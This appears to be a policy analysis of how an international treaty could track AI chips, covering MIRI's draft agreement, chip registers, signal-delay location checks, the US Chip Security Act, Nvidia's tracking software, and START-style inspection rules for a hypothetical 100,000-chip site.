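The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until developers can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A new international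 agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the tracking of chips.

Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The MIRI team calculates that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An owner could therefore reach the banned level on undeclared chips, but only slowly.

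Under the draft, small groups of chips count as one if they are in the same place, share fast connections or work on the same task. It would be illegal to train a model on 1,250 linked groups of 16 chips each, but inspectors would still have to discover the links. The draft also bans moving small groups between sites to defeat monitoring, a tactic that resembles the "hot bunking" that worried American analysts of mobile missiles.

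A single missile at an undeclared site violated START, but eight H100s found in an office may be legal under the MIRI draft, so a sighting proves less. A lower threshold would help but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult.

Governments would have 120 days to find all the covered clusters, move them to declared facilities where necessary and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers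 already do.

The register would be due on the day the moves end, so chips could disappear in transit before anyone had listed them. The agency could ask for records of who held the chips at each stage, and inspectors could accompany the shipments, but neither step would help with chips the inspectors didn't know about.

After that, a government would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, and the agency would have to approve the transfer. Inspectors could watch it. For a transfer between countries, both governments would also agree with the agency on the route and the handover. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first, and the government would report the move as soon as practicable.

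This is much stricter than START, which required one day's notice of a relocation but no one's consent. The United States and China could each veto the agency's decisions, so on the draft's wording China could stop an American company from moving servers from Texas to Ohio. A separate article creates a presumption that the agency will approve transfers within and between member countries, but it does not remove the veto. It seems unlikely that either government would accept this for its military's chips.

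The transfer rule also has no minimum size. At the earlier estimate of nearly 14,000 chip moves a day worldwide, about 190,000 chips would be in their notice period at any time. The agency could handle the notices only if owners grouped chips into shipments and software approved the routine shipments.

The draft handles broken chips more carefully than START handled broken launchers. A defective chip counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report 1,000 working chips as broken and install them somewhere else.

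START let launchers scatter to survive an attack, but the MIRI draft would gather chips together, partly so that other governments could disable them more easily if a country broke the treaty and raced ahead. A government that complied would therefore make its computing power easier to destroy. The danger would increase most for small clusters that owners had to move into larger buildings, because many of these had been in unknown locations.

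### Registers of chips

A treaty could also allow chips to be kept in many places and track who has each one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early plan of this kind, in which governments monitor the supply chain so that nobody can amass a large stock of untracked chips. Consumer devices would be exempt.

In a basic register, the manufacturer enters each new chip with a serial number and its first owner. When the owner sells it, seller and buyer both report the sale, so a false report by one of them creates a mismatch. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the listed owners to produce the chips. An owner who cannot produce a chip needs a sales report or a destruction certificate to account for it.

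Shavit also proposed that each chip's firmware, its built-in software, occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The owner would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced that model. A chip that spent two months at a secret site might then hold evidence of what it did there, whereas a missile could not record where it had been. This works only if the chip has the right firmware and inspectors eventually obtain the chip.

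Baker and colleagues combine mechanisms inside the chips with equipment in the surrounding building, such as taps on network cables and sensors that help to estimate the amount of computing. They also include whistleblower programmes and other measures aimed at people. When the chips are moved, the taps and sensors stay behind. They may confirm that the old site is doing less computing, but they cannot show what the chips do next, so monitoring has to start again at the destination.

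Many of the more sophisticated verification methods are not ready, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace them. For a shipment, inspectors could count the servers as a crew loads them, seal the truck, and check the seal when it arrives. This is possible with existing tools, though it takes a lot of people.

Chips sold before the rules began are the weakest part of any register. MIRI's team argues that the danger depends on how many of these chips are untracked, not on their share of the total.

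Governments can search for old chips at home by requiring owners to report them, following distributors' sales records, interviewing the technicians who build data centres and investigating suspected concealment. A government that wants to hide its own chips will not use these powers against itself, so other countries would still depend on intelligence, informants and inspections of suspicious sites.

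### What a fast reply proves

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after time t means that the chip is no farther from the server than

d = ct/2

The speed of light, c, is about 300,000 km per second, and dividing by two accounts for the signal's round trip. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip is within about 1,500 km. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km.

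| Reply time | Furthest distance at the speed of light | Furthest distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

The larger distance is the safe one to use against a determined cheater, who might send the signal by radio at nearly the speed of light. Delaying a chip's reply makes it seem farther away, but its owner cannot make it seem nearer, because passing the message through another computer only adds time.

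The time the chip takes to sign also affects the distance estimate. If the server subtracts 4 ms from the total for signing, an owner who finds a way to sign in 1 ms gains 3 ms, enough to put the chip 450 km farther away than the server calculates. The safe approach is to subtract nothing and accept a larger circle.

Signal delay can rule out distant countries. All of mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 ms is not in mainland China. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that a chip was not across the border. To place a chip within 1 km, the server would need a reply in less than 7 millionths of a second, and the chip would take far longer than that to sign one. Signal delay could therefore show that a chip is inside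 an area the size of a START deployment area, which has a radius of about 200 km, but not that it is in a particular building.

The reply also proves only that something holding the secret key is nearby. If an owner extracts the key and puts it in a cheap computer beside the server, the chip can be anywhere. A chip that is switched off or packed in a crate does not reply, so a missing reply gives inspectors a reason to visit but does not prove that anyone has diverted the chip. The reply does not reveal what the chip is computing or for whom.

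Neither side would accept electronic tracking of its missiles, but the military objection to tracking is weaker for data centres because their locations are seldom secret.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The bill would require a way to check the location of exported chips, through inspections, statements by companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose the method and give it up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

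One of the permitted methods is a "periodic" audit of the site. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert in law, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating chips before the auditors came. START guarded against this by having inspectors name the base only after they had landed. Commerce could still choose to audit without notice.

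The bill would cover chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It apparently wouldn't cover a chip already installed abroad unless the chip moved or changed owners. It would also exempt chips inside the United States, which makes sense for an export control but not for a treaty, because China would want the same information about American chips.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Nvidia's later conduct makes Foster's account more believable.

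By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and two other export controls to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China opposed this. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of 4 December.

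Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that in August 2025 Nvidia rejected proposals for "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, arguing that they would give hackers a way in. Checking a chip's location does not require the ability to disable it. But any system that accepts outside messages needs good security, and a government would not want a rival to be able to sabotage its chips through the rival's location server.

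Nvidia introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Customers could choose whether to use it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). Nvidia later reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

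Fleet Intelligence infers a chip's location from data its server reports and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can show the results to US government auditors. It covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the 7 million Nvidia had shipped from its two main recent generations by October 2025. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so its value depends on somebody comparing the chips that report with those Nvidia sold. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites.

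A Chinese company can get around export controls by renting chips in Malaysia over the internet. Even perfect location data would miss this, because the chips stay where their owner declared them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules against such rentals and began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quoted an executive at an American server seller who supported extra safeguards but worried about delays for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

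A treaty could not simply adopt Nvidia's system. China would have little reason to trust an American company's account of American chips, and Huawei's chips do not run Nvidia's software. Each side would need to examine the code, be sure nobody had copied the keys, and have a server where the other side could not tamper with it. START avoided such problems by letting each owner apply its own serial numbers.

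### A site with 100,000 accelerators

In this example, a treaty applies START-style rules to a hypothetical site that holds 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, four to a rack, and needs about 160 MW. The limits are illustrative and do not come from any proposal.

| Rule | Version for this site | What inspectors count |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One fenced area of at most 1 sq km, with every building open to inspection | Buildings |
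| Capacity limit | Room, power and cooling for at most 105,000 H100s | Racks and megawatts |
| Advance notice | 72 hours before more than 16 chips leave | Shipments |
| Arrival report | Within 48 hours, with all serial numbers | Servers, with a sample of chips |
| Cap on chips in transit | 5,000 at once | Chips listed in open shipments |
| Time limit | Seven days for a trip within the country | Shipments |
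| Random checks | Four visits a year, with the halls named after arrival | Servers and chips |
| Repairs | A workshop on the site, and at most 200 chips at a declared outside shop | Chips |

The boundary is easy to apply to chips, since their owner has no military reason to take them outside it. For the capacity limit, which copies START's ban on spare garage space, the owner should declare the site's computing power as well as its megawatts. If the owner replaced the H100s with chips that did twice as much work per watt, the site would have the computing power of 200,000 H100s on the same electricity supply. Ordinary computers in the same halls could also hide spare capacity, which is one reason to keep them in separate buildings.

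Suppose the owner sells 500 servers containing 4,000 chips to another declared site. On 1 March it reports the servers' number, type, destination and departure date. On 4 March inspectors count the servers, watch the crew load them and seal the trucks. The trucks arrive on 7 March, and other inspectors check the seals. The buyer sends in the serial numbers by 9 March. The register now shows 96,000 chips at the first site and 4,000 more at the second.

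It makes sense to count every server in such a shipment, which carries 4,000 chips in 500 servers. If two servers were missing, along with their 16 chips, inspectors would have to check about 390 of the 500 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing, so they might as well check them all. They can then open a few to make sure the chips are inside. Tracking each chip separately on the road would add a lot of paperwork and little information.

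The advance notice can include serial numbers, which START avoided for missiles. But the shipment is worth about $125 million at MIRI's 2025 price, and a leaked route would help thieves, so the owner could give the route only to the inspectors on the trucks.

START's 25-day limit for relocations would be far too long under a strict treaty that bans runs of 10^24 operations. On MIRI's assumptions, 4,000 diverted H100s could complete such a run in about three days once installed. Even the seven-day limit here would be too long without the seals. By Parshall's figures, the same chips would need about ten years to perform 10^27 operations, so late deliveries could be acceptable under a treaty with that threshold.

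A percentage cap works badly as well. START's 15 percent would let 15,000 chips leave this site at once, three-quarters of the cluster in Parshall's example. For a country with 5 million chips, it would allow 750,000. A much lower cap is possible because chips do not need to move often. If each chip moved once every four years and each trip took ten days, only about 0.7 percent would be in transit at once. A national cap of 1 percent would therefore rarely restrict trade, but it would still allow the same country to have 50,000 chips in transit. Those chips at least could not compute while crated, unlike a launcher, which can fire while it is on the road. The cap would limit the damage if the seals failed, but it could not replace them.

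A random sample of 300 chips gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding a 1 percent shortage, but they have to spread the sample over about 300 servers. If they checked all eight chips in each of 38 servers to save time, and the owner had removed whole servers, their chance would fall to about 32 percent. Inspectors also need to check more than the outside of a server, because an empty case looks the same. The chips could sign a message to prove that they are present, which would be less disruptive than opening a machine in the middle of a training run.

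The repair exception needs a tight limit. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and each was away for a month of repairs, about 410 would be outside the site on an average day, enough for 25 groups of 16. A limit of 200 would require the repair shop to return or replace each chip within about two weeks. The shop must also report when it sends back a different chip, or the register will soon fill with innocent errors that hide deliberate ones.

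Some START rules would not work for accelerators. Opening a building's roof would show a satellite nothing useful. Inspectors also could not ignore small containers, as they could under START, because an employee could carry a chip out in a bag. Guards at the gate can stop racks from leaving unreported, but only later sampling is likely to reveal the gradual loss of single chips.

Companies would object that a full register exposes their plans. The number of chips and how they are connected reveal a lot about the models a developer intends to train. START's parties kept coordinates and site diagrams confidential, and a chip treaty could keep its register confidential too, though many more people would handle the data. The owner could also submit the list in encrypted form and unlock only the entries that inspectors picked, with no way to change the others afterwards. But inspectors might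 be unable to check whether the same chip appeared on two locked lists.

### The case for lighter rules

A simpler arrangement could be modeled on New START. Owners would put a serial number on every chip, update the register within five days after a move and accept a fixed number of inspections. They could move chips without getting permission, giving a reason or waiting in a queue.

Dropping advance notice would lose less for chips than it did for missiles. Advance notice under START let the other side point its satellites at the launchers, but satellites cannot tell a truck full of servers from a truck full of furniture. Advance notice of a chip shipment is useful mainly if inspectors come to watch the loading. They will not do that for the thousands of small sales and repairs each day, so a report afterwards is almost as good in those cases. Reporting afterwards would also spare companies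 from telling a foreign government about purchases they had not yet made.

Whether large shipments can safely be reported after they arrive depends on how many chips a banned project would need, and for how long. If a trip takes ten days and the report comes five days later, the location of 4,000 chips could be unknown for 15 days. That gap is harmless if the project needs 20,000 chips for two years, but serious if it needs 4,000 for three days. As algorithms improve, such a project would need fewer chips or less time, so a treaty that started with light rules would have to tighten them.

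New START's lighter rules also followed 15 years of START inspections. A first treaty on accelerators would begin with millions of chips, and nobody would have checked them or visited their owners. It would need the stricter rules most in its early years, when governments would have the least practice applying them.
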